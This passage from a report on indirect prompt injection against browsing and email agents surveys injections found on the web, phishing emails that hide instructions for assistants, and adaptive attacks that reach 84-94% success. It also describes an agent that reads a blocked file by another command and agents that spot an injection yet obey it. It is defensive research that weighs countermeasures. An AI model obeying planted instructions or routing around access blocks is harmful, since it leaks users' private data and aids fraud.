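| Disrupt an AI system or corrupt its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems reusing content or personal information | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
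| Extract data | 13 | 10 |

In this collection, people used 13 injections to try to extract data, nine to get the AI system to reveal its developer's instructions and four to get secrets. They used 2,141, about 165 times as many, to try to stop AI systems from reusing people's personal information.

In the Common Crawl data, site operators had placed 81% of the injections on their own sites, unlike the stranger who planted a review for Hanne's agent. Only 220 injections (1.8%) were in comments and other contributions from users. The large total therefore mostly reflects website owners trying to control or annoy AI visitors, and it is weak evidence of how often outsiders attack a site's users.

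Yet the count probably misses some of the most effective attacks. Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases, many of which are commands to abandon a model's instructions, so it is unsurprising that 99% of the injections they found were direct attempts to override the task. An instruction disguised as a helpful notice, like those Shapira and colleagues used against browsing agents, might contain none of those phrases. The search could also miss text in other languages or in pictures, and pages that show instructions only to AI agents. Google's scan has many of the same gaps, and since both teams used Common Crawl, their results are not fully independent.

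### How often models followed the real text

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether these injections worked. They randomly chose 100 distinct injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 runs (1.6%).

Small models obeyed hidden instructions in 4.2% of runs, compared with 0.6% for closed-source models such as OpenAI's GPT series. When the researchers reduced a page to plain text, models obeyed 3.9% of the time, and small models 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.1% when models received the page's code. The researchers think the code showed that an instruction was hidden from human readers, while in plain text it looked like any other sentence.

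That comparison overstates how protective page code is. About a fifth of the runs with page code ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model. Those runs produced no summary, so they don't show that the model resisted the injection. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still obeyed it.

These are the best available figures for instructions that people had actually published, but they still come from a test. The models could only write summaries. Some obeyed by answering in German or writing in a particular style, and a model that does this might still refuse to open a mailbox and send its contents to a stranger. On the other hand, most of the instructions were crude, and nobody had tailored them to the models tested.

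### Scam pages written for AI readers

Some instructions on live pages come from criminals. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained hidden instructions for any AI system reviewing the advertisement to approve it. Unit 42 first reported the page in December 2025 and believes it was the first known injection of this kind aimed at an advertisement checker. It knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a checker in real use.

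In another case, the injected text promoted a phishing site that imitated a well-known betting platform. The attackers wanted AI systems to recommend the site so that people would trust and visit it. Here the agent would lead victims to a phishing page without supplying any information about them, which is almost the reverse of its role in Hanne's story.

Unit 42 also lists leaks of sensitive information and unauthorised payments among the aims it observed, and concludes that attackers are actively weaponising the technique. What the attackers wrote supports that conclusion but does not show whether the attacks worked. Unit 42 rates each attack's severity by its intent because defenders can see little about which methods succeed. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells products that detect these attacks.

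The security company Forcepoint found similar attempts at fraud and reported them in the same week as Google. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, one page contained complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can spend money. Another page steered agents towards a donation link. A separate instruction appeared on many sites and may have been a test of which AI systems were vulnerable.

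Identical wording on several domains is weak evidence of a criminal operation. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections in their study, and one appeared on 1,018 hosts. Most of these injections had nothing to do with fraud, so people evidently copy them from one another for many reasons. Forcepoint took the shared wording it found as a sign of organised tools, and it may be right about the pages it saw. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

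### Phishing emails with a second audience

Email is closer to the private information an attacker would want from Hanne. Most of the evidence about it comes from companies that sell email security, and that evidence has changed over the past year and a half.

Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* reported in July 2025 that attackers were hiding malicious prompts in harmless-looking emails. But in May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott of Sublime Security wrote that attacks on agents managing a mailbox were mostly proofs of concept and would remain uncommon until many people used such agents. Most of the hidden text they saw was meant to make an AI spam filter classify a scam as legitimate. One fake storage notice contained text from a real Adidas newsletter and another scam contained a passage from a romance novel, neither of which included instructions for an AI system.

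By October, both companies had described emails that contained instructions for an assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a campaign that Barracuda analysed. The email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain. It had a password-protected attachment, meant for the human reader, that would lead to stolen credentials or malware. It also had hidden instructions that could make an assistant's inbox summary present the email as legitimate or urgent. A recipient who had ignored the email might then open it because of the summary.

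Another email in Barracuda's collection was an invoice with hidden text instructing the assistant to add a false priority task to its summary. The task asked the employee to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino does not mention any assistant that followed the instructions.

*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that Sublime observed on 22 October, in which fake invoices for about $88,000 were sent mainly to financial controllers. The sender posed as a founder or chief executive of the recipient's organisation and included an invented earlier conversation. A hidden instruction told any agent reading the message to forward it, with the invoice, to an address that appeared to belong to the organisation's accounts-payable staff. An invoice forwarded by the financial controller would presumably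 look more trustworthy than one from outside.

This is the clearest of these cases of a criminal trying to make someone else's agent send a fraudulent message. It did not involve stealing data, because the message would have stayed inside the organisation. The attacker also seems to have researched the targets beforehand, so personal information helped the attacker write the injection and was not collected through it.

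Sublime tried the message on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the attack and advised the user to report it. Trent doesn't mention a model that forwarded the email or an organisation that paid.

The companies have a commercial interest in these findings. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* advertises protection against this type of attack, and Barracuda also sells email security. There is little reason to doubt that the emails exist, but it is less clear how common they are, since a vendor benefits from publicising even a rare attack and neither company has published a count. The only rough figure comes from Bertiger and Wescott, who wrote in May that they seldom saw the kind of injection that makes headlines (less than 1%), but did not say what this was a percentage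 of. Their article is somewhat more credible because it played down a threat that their employer sells protection against, although it also promoted Sublime's ability to catch the more common kind.

Hidden text can also mislead investigators about the attacker's target. Microsoft (2026) set up a search for emails with invisible characters that can carry instructions to an AI system. Matches rose sharply on 9 February 2026 because finance-themed phishing emails used the characters to get past ordinary filters. An early version of the search had also matched harmless flag emojis. A count of emails with hidden text would therefore exaggerate the number of attacks on agents. The attacker's purpose is much clearer in the invoice campaign, where the decoded text was an order to forward the message.

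### Criminal tools and stolen accounts

In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools for injecting instructions into the content that AI agents read. This suggests that some of them expect such attacks to be profitable. Ready-made tools would also let people with little technical skill attempt them. But the development of these tools is evidence only that criminals intend to attack agents this way, not that any user's agent has followed injected instructions.

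Criminals can also instruct an agent without injecting anything. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) demonstrates what could happen after an attacker takes over an employee's email account. The attacker asks Microsoft's Copilot how the organisation is structured and which conversations are under way. Copilot then helps draft an email to the chief executive in the employee's writing style, based on their existing conversation.

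Like the attack on Hanne, this one ends with private correspondence turned into a tailored phishing message. However, Copilot is following instructions from someone logged in as its user, so resistance to prompt injection would not help. This was a demonstration rather than a real crime, but Ho and colleagues' study of hijacked employee accounts showed that the first step, taking over an account, is fairly common.

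A real case of this kind would show that criminals had used an agent to collect personal information. It should not count as evidence for the second link in the chain, because nobody would have hijacked the agent.

### Why a complete case would be hard to recognise

To confirm the whole chain, an investigator would need the injected text, a record of the agent reading it and sending out the data, and a phishing message that used the same data. Different people are likely to hold these three pieces of evidence.

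Suppose Hanne recognises the hotel email as a fraud and reports it. She would probably suspect the hotel or the booking site first, because both know her dates. Her two colleagues also have the details in their mailboxes, and either could have had a password stolen. Her webmail's records would show that the booking confirmations were opened from her usual browser while she was logged in, just as if she had read them herself. She would also have no reason to connect that day's hotel comparison with an email that arrived a week later.

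The planted review may also have disappeared. When Khodayari and colleagues rechecked pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections they had found in the visible part of the code (1,583 of 4,608) were gone. Some sites may have shown the researchers' automated browser a different page, but others had removed or changed the content. An investigator who began with the phishing email might find nothing left to link it to the agent.

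AI companies are better placed to find a case because their records may include both the hostile page and what the agent did next. OpenAI has said that most of the known attempts to extract secrets from ChatGPT conversations fail. Some may have succeeded, though the attempts may include researchers' tests. Even a company with complete records would see only the theft, unless a victim later sent it the phishing message.

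A simple calculation shows how much the lack of a published case could mean. Let N be the number of complete attacks that have taken place, and d the probability that someone recognises a given attack, traces it back to the agent and publishes it. If the attacks are independent, the probability that none becomes public is

(1 − d)ᴺ

Nobody has measured d, so these values are illustrative. If d is 1%, there is about a 61% chance that 50 attacks would all stay unknown, but less than a 1% chance that 500 would. If d is 0.1%, even 500 attacks would have a 61% chance of all staying unknown. The absence of known attacks is therefore poor evidence that the attack has never happened. It is better evidence that the attack has not happened very many times, particularly because a campaign with many victims would give investigators more chances to notice a pattern.

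There are also good reasons to think such attacks have been rare so far. Google points out that criminals weigh costs against benefits and that prompt injection used to be difficult and unreliable. An attacker who wants to read someone's email can still try to steal the password, which works whether or not the victim has an agent. Google expects attacks to become more common and sophisticated as agents become more capable, and therefore more valuable targets, and as criminals use their own agents to make attacks cheaper.

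## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

The most dependable defences limit what an agent can reach or send, so they still work after its model has started following an attacker's instructions. Training and injection detectors make a takeover less likely, but an attacker who can keep trying often gets past them. Stronger limits remove more of the abilities that make an agent useful.

Willison calls the combination that makes theft possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, find private data and send it to the attacker. The theft fails if any one is missing, and Willison argues that removing one is the only reliable way to prevent such attacks. A filter that stops 99% of them isn't good enough, because attackers will look for the 1% that get through.

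An attack needs private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, and Willison considers the last of these the easiest to remove. That may be true of a chatbot that only occasionally fetches a page, but a browsing agent sends a request every time it opens an address, and any request can carry data out. The agent can't avoid untrusted content either, since the hotel pages Hanne wants to compare include reviews by strangers. Private data is usually the easiest of the three for her to remove.

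The trifecta describes the conditions for data theft, so removing one of them doesn't prevent every kind of harm. A hijacked agent with no private data can still give Hanne a false comparison. If it can send email, it can also send a message the attacker wrote in full.

### Training models and detecting injections

Developers train models to ignore planted instructions by showing them examples. Shapira and colleagues expect this to help most against familiar attacks, and note that developers have to keep updating the examples. Many products also use a detector, often a smaller model, to scan what the agent reads. According to Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, the company's detectors look for commands in hidden text, altured images and deceptive buttons, and the product adjusts Claude's behaviour when they find one. Such safeguards brought takeover rates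 close to zero in Anthropic's own tests, but the company calls prompt injection "far from a solved problem".

A detector's results depend heavily on the test. Perplexity's BrowseSafe detector, released in 2025, is accompanied by a benchmark of attacks embedded in realistic page code (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025, *BrowseSafe*). The Decoder reported a detection rate of 91% for the detector. When Wang and colleagues tested it on their own hostile pages, it missed 41% to 64% of them, depending on the site imitated, and flagged 7% to 39% of clean pages. WebSentinel, a detector from some of the same researchers, missed at most 1% of the hostile pages but flagged up to 44% of the clean ones.

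*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Perplexity and two universities, used more realistic material. Its 32,187 test pages are based on injections that a deployed browser agent encountered over the previous year. At least 399 of these injections were meant to extract data, compared with the 13 that Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web. Some may have been users' or researchers' experiments, and the figures don't show whether the agent obeyed them.

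Chen and colleagues paired each hostile page with a copy that lacked the injection and trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, to tell them apart. Given the page's code, it caught about 98% of injections and flagged 1.35% of clean pages. Given a simplified text version, it caught about 94% and flagged 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate general-purpose model in the comparison, flagged 14% to 15% of clean pages.

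Even a small false-alarm rate matters when hostile pages are rare. If h is the share of pages that are hostile, r the share of hostile pages the detector catches and f the share of clean pages it flags, then the share of alarms that are real is

hr / (hr + (1 − h)f)

If one page in 1,000 is hostile, only about one alarm in 80 would be real at the detector's error rates for simplified text. A stricter setting reduced false alarms on the same text to 0.88%, which would make about one alarm in 12 real, but the detector would then miss roughly 16% of injections instead of 6%.

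Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when an attacker adapts. Their program tried an injection on an agent, studied why it had failed and rewrote it, up to 64 times for each of 1,024 tasks. The agent ran on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite:

| Protection | Hijacked on first attempt | Within 8 attempts | Within 64 attempts | Ordinary tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 4.00% | 78.91% | 93.55% | 97.85% |
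| BrowseSafe-Guard | 1.37% | 60.35% | 84.18% | 91.21% |

The detector cut the success rate of the original attacks by about two-thirds, but helped much less when the attacker had 64 attempts. It also made the agent fail about one more ordinary task in 15. The stranger who plants a review for Hanne's agent doesn't learn from the agent whether an attempt worked, but could practise on their own copy of the same product and post only the version that worked.

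The choice of model mattered more than the detector. For attacks that had to change something, such as a file or a message, the success rate within 64 attempts was 82% for Flash-Lite without the detector and 67% with it. For Claude Sonnet 5, it was 8% without a detector.

A model that can spot an injection may still follow it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page when asked only to check for attacks. Even partial compliance counted as following, and agents had instructions not to pause for confirmation, so the attacks did not necessarily succeed in full. The finding is consistent with Wu and colleagues' ScamWorld results, in which agents often mentioned a warning sign and went ahead anyway.

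Shapira and colleagues propose using a separate model as a judge. It receives only the user's request and the agent's next action, so text on the page can't influence it directly. In Hanne's case, the judge might flag sending booking details to an unknown site, but it would be less likely to flag opening her webmail, since she did ask about her bookings. The judge slows every step, and Shapira and colleagues did not test how well it works.

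*Building Browser Agents* (2025) concludes that detection usually makes attacks less likely to succeed without eliminating any class of attack. It treats even a very low failure rate as unacceptable for an agent with access to email or banking.

### Limiting which sites the agent can reach

Running the agent in a separate browser profile with no logins keeps private accounts out of its reach. If Hanne does this, a hostile review can't make the agent read her mail, however persuasive the text is. The protection ends if she signs in to her webmail in that profile or imports cookies from her main browser.

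This measure is less convenient for her because she has to look up the three bookings herself and tell the agent the hotels and dates. She should leave out everything else, because in the hidden-field tests two of the three Claude models gave away pasted details more readily than details they had to fetch. Her agent could still leak the dates, but the names and phone number in her confirmations would be safe.

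Blocking particular sites is a narrower version of the same idea. Hanne could keep her usual browser but forbid the agent to open her bank and webmail. Shapira and colleagues point out that such limits need careful adjustment to protect the important accounts without stopping legitimate work. A block also has to cover every route to the data. Willison describes how Google's coding tool Antigravity refused to open a protected file, and the model then read it with a different command.

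Google's Agent Origin Sets limit which sites the agent in Chrome can open for a given task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that it isn't clear how Chrome decides which sites are related to the task, or whether hostile text could influence the decision. This limit would help Hanne more if her task had nothing to do with email, because Chrome could treat her webmail as related to her bookings.

All these limits depend on the browser accepting orders only from its user. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues exploited a bug in the part of the browser that displays pages to forge messages to the more trusted part that runs the agent. The attack worked on all nine products they tested, two open-source agentic browsers and seven extensions, and in one demonstration they sent spear-phishing emails in the victim's name. They recommend that products verify where each order came from and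 restrict which parts of the browser can read stored data. The attack needs a serious browser bug, but between 2023 and 2025 researchers disclosed a suitable one in Chrome about every two months. Installing browser updates promptly therefore also protects the agent.

### SOPGuard and data that moves between sites

SOPGuard (Wang et al., June 2026) lets an agent read several sites but checks any data it writes from one site to another. It restores part of the same-origin policy by labelling everything the agent reads.

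When Hanne's agent opens her webmail, SOPGuard stores the text with the webmail's origin. If the agent then writes a summary, SOPGuard asks the model which stored items it used and gives the summary all of their labels. For a new piece of text d, made from earlier items in the set J, the labels are

O(d) = ⋃ O(j), for every j in J

Before the agent types the text into a page, SOPGuard compares these labels with that page's origin. If any label differs, it pauses the agent and asks the user to approve or deny the transfer. SOPGuard would therefore warn the user if the agent tried to enter text from Hanne's mail into a form on a hostile page.

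To test the system, Wang and colleagues built SOPBench, a collection of mostly artificial websites. In the main tests, the agent handled private information on one site and then did an ordinary task on another, where an injection told it to copy that information. A run counted as a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted. Commercial products often failed. In Comet, 87 of 90 attempts succeeded in moving private data into a hostile imitation of Google Forms.

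The researchers added SOPGuard to BrowserOS. These are the violation rates for private data from an email page, with GPT-5.4 as the model:

| Site that received the data | Hand-written injection | Injection improved by repeated testing | Either injection, with SOPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 27% | 62% | 0% |
| Reddit | 28% | 68% | 0% |
| Google Forms | 100% | 100% | 0% |

SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to zero throughout the benchmark, including in the tests with no attacker, where the rate had been 100%. But a transfer that the user approves doesn't count as a violation, so harmful transfers could still happen if users approve them. The experiments didn't measure which transfers people would approve.

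SOPGuard had little effect on usefulness. On three general tests of web tasks, GPT-5.4's scores changed from 0.328 to 0.324, from 0.220 to 0.212 and from 0.156 to 0.167, and all three differences could be due to chance. These tests could miss some loss of usefulness, because GPT-5.4 scored low even without SOPGuard and a task it already fails can't show a decline. On 100 harmless tasks that involved several sites, it scored 1.000 with and without SOPGuard. Across the three models in the study, tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer. Labelling also requires extra model calls, which cost money.

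The main weakness is that the agent's own model decides where new text came from, so an attacker can try to mislead it. Its labels were usually accurate, with GPT-5.4 scoring at least 0.955 out of 1 for overlap with the correct answer. Wang and colleagues wrote injections to mislead the model and found that hand-written ones barely raised the violation rate, while ones improved by repeated testing raised it slightly. They acknowledge that stronger attacks may be possible.

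SOPGuard also can't stop a leak within one site, like the one in the *SPIDES* test, because the labels match.

### CaMeL and fixing the plan in advance

SOPGuard uses information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go. CaMeL, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), applies the same idea more strictly by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the task.

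CaMeL divides the work between two models. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The reading model handles untrusted text and extracts values such as prices, but it can't use tools or add steps to the program. Ordinary software runs the program, records the source of each value and who may receive it, and checks each action against a set of rules before carrying it out.

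For Hanne's request, the program might find the three bookings in her webmail, open the hotels' pages, extract the cancellation terms and show her a table. The planted review reaches only the reading model, so it could make that model return a false cancellation date, but it couldn't add a step that sends her confirmations to a stranger.

An attacker could still tamper with a step that the user did request. Suppose Hanne also asks the agent to email her booking number to the hotel. The review might cause the reading model to return the attacker's address instead of the hotel's, and the program would send the number there. The record of sources can help prevent this, because a rule could require Hanne's approval before the program sends booking details to an address taken from a web page.

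CaMeL's protection is stronger than a detector's because it doesn't depend on the planning model recognising an attack, but it makes the agent less flexible. A program can work well for an assistant with a few predictable tools, such as "search mail" and "send mail". On an unfamiliar website, an agent often can't identify the button it needs until the page has loaded, and a planner that reads the page to find it is again exposed to the page's text. Someone also has to write the rules, and rules that require constant approval would create problems of their own.

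### Checks on outgoing data

If an attack gets past the earlier defences, software can still inspect what the agent is about to send. *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, by Roy, Halder and colleagues, argues for controls on an agent's output that don't depend on its own judgement. In their tests, agents often sent highly sensitive data even when they voiced suspicion. A separate program could have blocked a social security number whatever the agent had concluded about the site.

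However, whether data is safe to share depends on where it is going. A filter that looks only at the data would have to allow Hanne's phone number in both a hotel's booking form and an attacker's, or block it in both. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to copy a shipping address from a shop and send it to a trusted contact. SOPGuard therefore prompts the user instead of blocking every transfer between sites.

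The two positions suit different kinds of information. A program can apply a fixed rule to a password, which should normally go only to the site it belongs to. It could do the same for a social security number, with a short list of approved recipients. Names, phone numbers and travel dates have many legitimate recipients, so a useful check must also account for the destination and the user's task.

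In tests, a model can judge from context whether an agent's action leaks the user's data. *AgentDAM* (2025), a privacy benchmark that runs on working copies of websites, uses an evaluator to check each action for such leaks. A live product would have to make this judgement before each action, and a mistake would either block a legitimate booking or expose the user's details.

Lists of approved destinations also need upkeep. Willison describes a flaw in Salesforce's business agent, which could load images only from approved addresses. One of those addresses used an expired domain. Security researchers registered the domain and received data about the company's potential customers. Salesforce corrected the list and stopped the agent from producing links to unapproved sites.

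Shahriar and colleagues measured leaks that occur through an agent's choices, and a text filter can't catch these. To prevent them, a defence would have to keep the private fact from reaching the agent before it visits the second site.

### Confirmations and sending limits

A confirmation step lets the user stop a harmful action. It should come before every email the agent sends from the user's account, because the receiving server's sender checks can't detect that the agent was hijacked. Shapira and colleagues expect confirmations to work best for unmistakable actions, such as switching on a camera. If planted text makes a visit to a hostile site look like part of the task, the confirmation may not appear at all.

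A confirmation also has to give the user enough information to decide well. SOPGuard's warning names the two sites involved, but Hanne might approve a transfer from her webmail to a hotel site without suspicion, since her request concerned both. She would be more likely to notice the attack if the warning also showed the text being transferred, with her colleagues' names in it. Liao and colleagues warn, however, that attackers can blend an attack into a page so well that human supervision becomes unreliable.

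Frequent requests make the problem worse. If Hanne has approved 50 harmless requests, she may approve the next one without reading it, which is known as confirmation fatigue. Wang and colleagues considered labelling each new text with every site the agent had visited, which would have been simpler and safer in theory. They rejected this because it would cause many needless warnings and frustrate users. A product can reduce fatigue by letting the agent read public pages freely and asking for approval only before the agent sends private data or does something hard to undo.

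A cap on new recipients limits the damage when a confirmation fails. In the earlier illustration of a self-spreading message, each hijacked agent wrote to 50 new people and took over two more agents on average (R = 2). With a cap of five new recipients a day, an agent that stayed hijacked for four days could write to only 20 people. With the same reading rate (80%) and takeover rate (5%):

R = 20 × 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.8

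The message would then die out. But if the agent stayed hijacked for a week, it could reach 35 people and R would be 1.4, so the cap works only if someone notices the takeover fairly quickly.

A cap would have hindered most of the attackers in Ho and colleagues' study, who wrote to dozens or hundreds of people. It would not protect Hanne's two colleagues, because they are already among her contacts and two emails are well below any practical limit. Shapira and colleagues similarly say that limits on an agent's actions in general restrict sustained abuse but may not prevent a single harmful act.

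### What each measure would mean for Hanne

| Measure | Effect on the attack | Cost to Hanne |
|---|---|---|
| Injection detector | Blocks many known attacks and fewer adapted ones | Sometimes blocks a harmless hotel page |
| Browser with no logins | Keeps the agent out of her mail | She looks up her bookings herself |
| Agent Origin Sets | May keep the agent away from unrelated accounts, but perhaps not her webmail | Little, if Chrome picks the right sites |
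| SOPGuard | Pauses before text from her mail goes into another site | An extra prompt when she books with details from her mail |
| CaMeL | Prevents the review from adding steps | The agent may fail on unfamiliar sites |
| Confirmation before sending | Stops an email if she reads and rejects it | She has to check every email |
| Cap on new recipients | Limits mass mailing, but not messages to her colleagues | Delays an invitation to a large group |

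For this task, a browser with no logins seems the best choice. She has to do a few minutes of work herself, but the agent can still do most of the comparison. That browser wouldn't be enough if she wanted the agent to answer her email every morning, because the agent would need access to her mailbox. She would then need the agent to ask for confirmation before sending, and strict limits on where text from the mailbox can go.

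### Logs that help afterwards

Logs can show what an agent did, though they don't stop an attack. A user can't tell from a finished task that all went well. In Chen and colleagues' tests with BrowseSafe-Guard, the agent also completed the user's task in 182 of the 194 successful attacks that had to change something.

A useful log records the pages the agent read before each action, the full address it contacted, what it typed or sent, the account it used and whether the user approved the action. The Copilot Cowork log left out the full contents of messages. Including them makes a log more useful but also makes it another store of personal information. The product should protect the log, delete it after a set time and prevent the agent from reading or changing it.

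Webmail services could help if they could distinguish an agent from its user. Shapira and colleagues propose that agents identify themselves to the sites they visit. Hanne's webmail could then show that an agent, not Hanne, had opened the booking confirmations. The proposal needs cooperation between agent developers, browser makers and websites, and attackers can use the same identification to show hostile text only to agents. The site that drew personal details out of Claude one link at a time did this, which made the attack harder for people to spot.

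### What to do after a suspected leak

If Hanne suspects that her agent has leaked something, she should stop it and not use it again until she has dealt with the cause. Before deleting anything, she should save the conversation, the activity log and the address of the suspicious page. These records may be the only way to find out what the agent read and where it sent the information.

Next, she should sign out of her webmail and other important accounts on all devices to end the sessions the agent could use, because closing a tab usually leaves her logged in. If the agent used a remote browser, she also has to clear the logins stored there. She should change any password the agent could have read, using a device or browser it doesn't control. Her sent mail, forwarding rules and connected apps are also worth checking, since a hijacked agent may have set up another way to reach her messages.

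She then needs to remove whatever could restart the attack, including the conversation with the hostile text, any suspicious email still in her mailbox, and any notes in the agent's memory that she doesn't recognise. If she can't tell which notes are safe, she should clear the whole memory, which deleting her chats may not do. She should also remove any browser extension she doesn't recognise or need.

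None of this recovers the stolen information, so the last step is to make it less useful. Hanne should warn her two colleagues by phone or in person, since the attacker may be able to send messages from her account. She should tell them that someone may know the hotel, the dates and who is travelling, so a message that mentions these could still be fraudulent. This would help them more than a general warning about phishing. She should also call the hotel on a number she finds independently and ask it not to accept changes to the booking by email. If the agent could see her card details, she should contact her bank.
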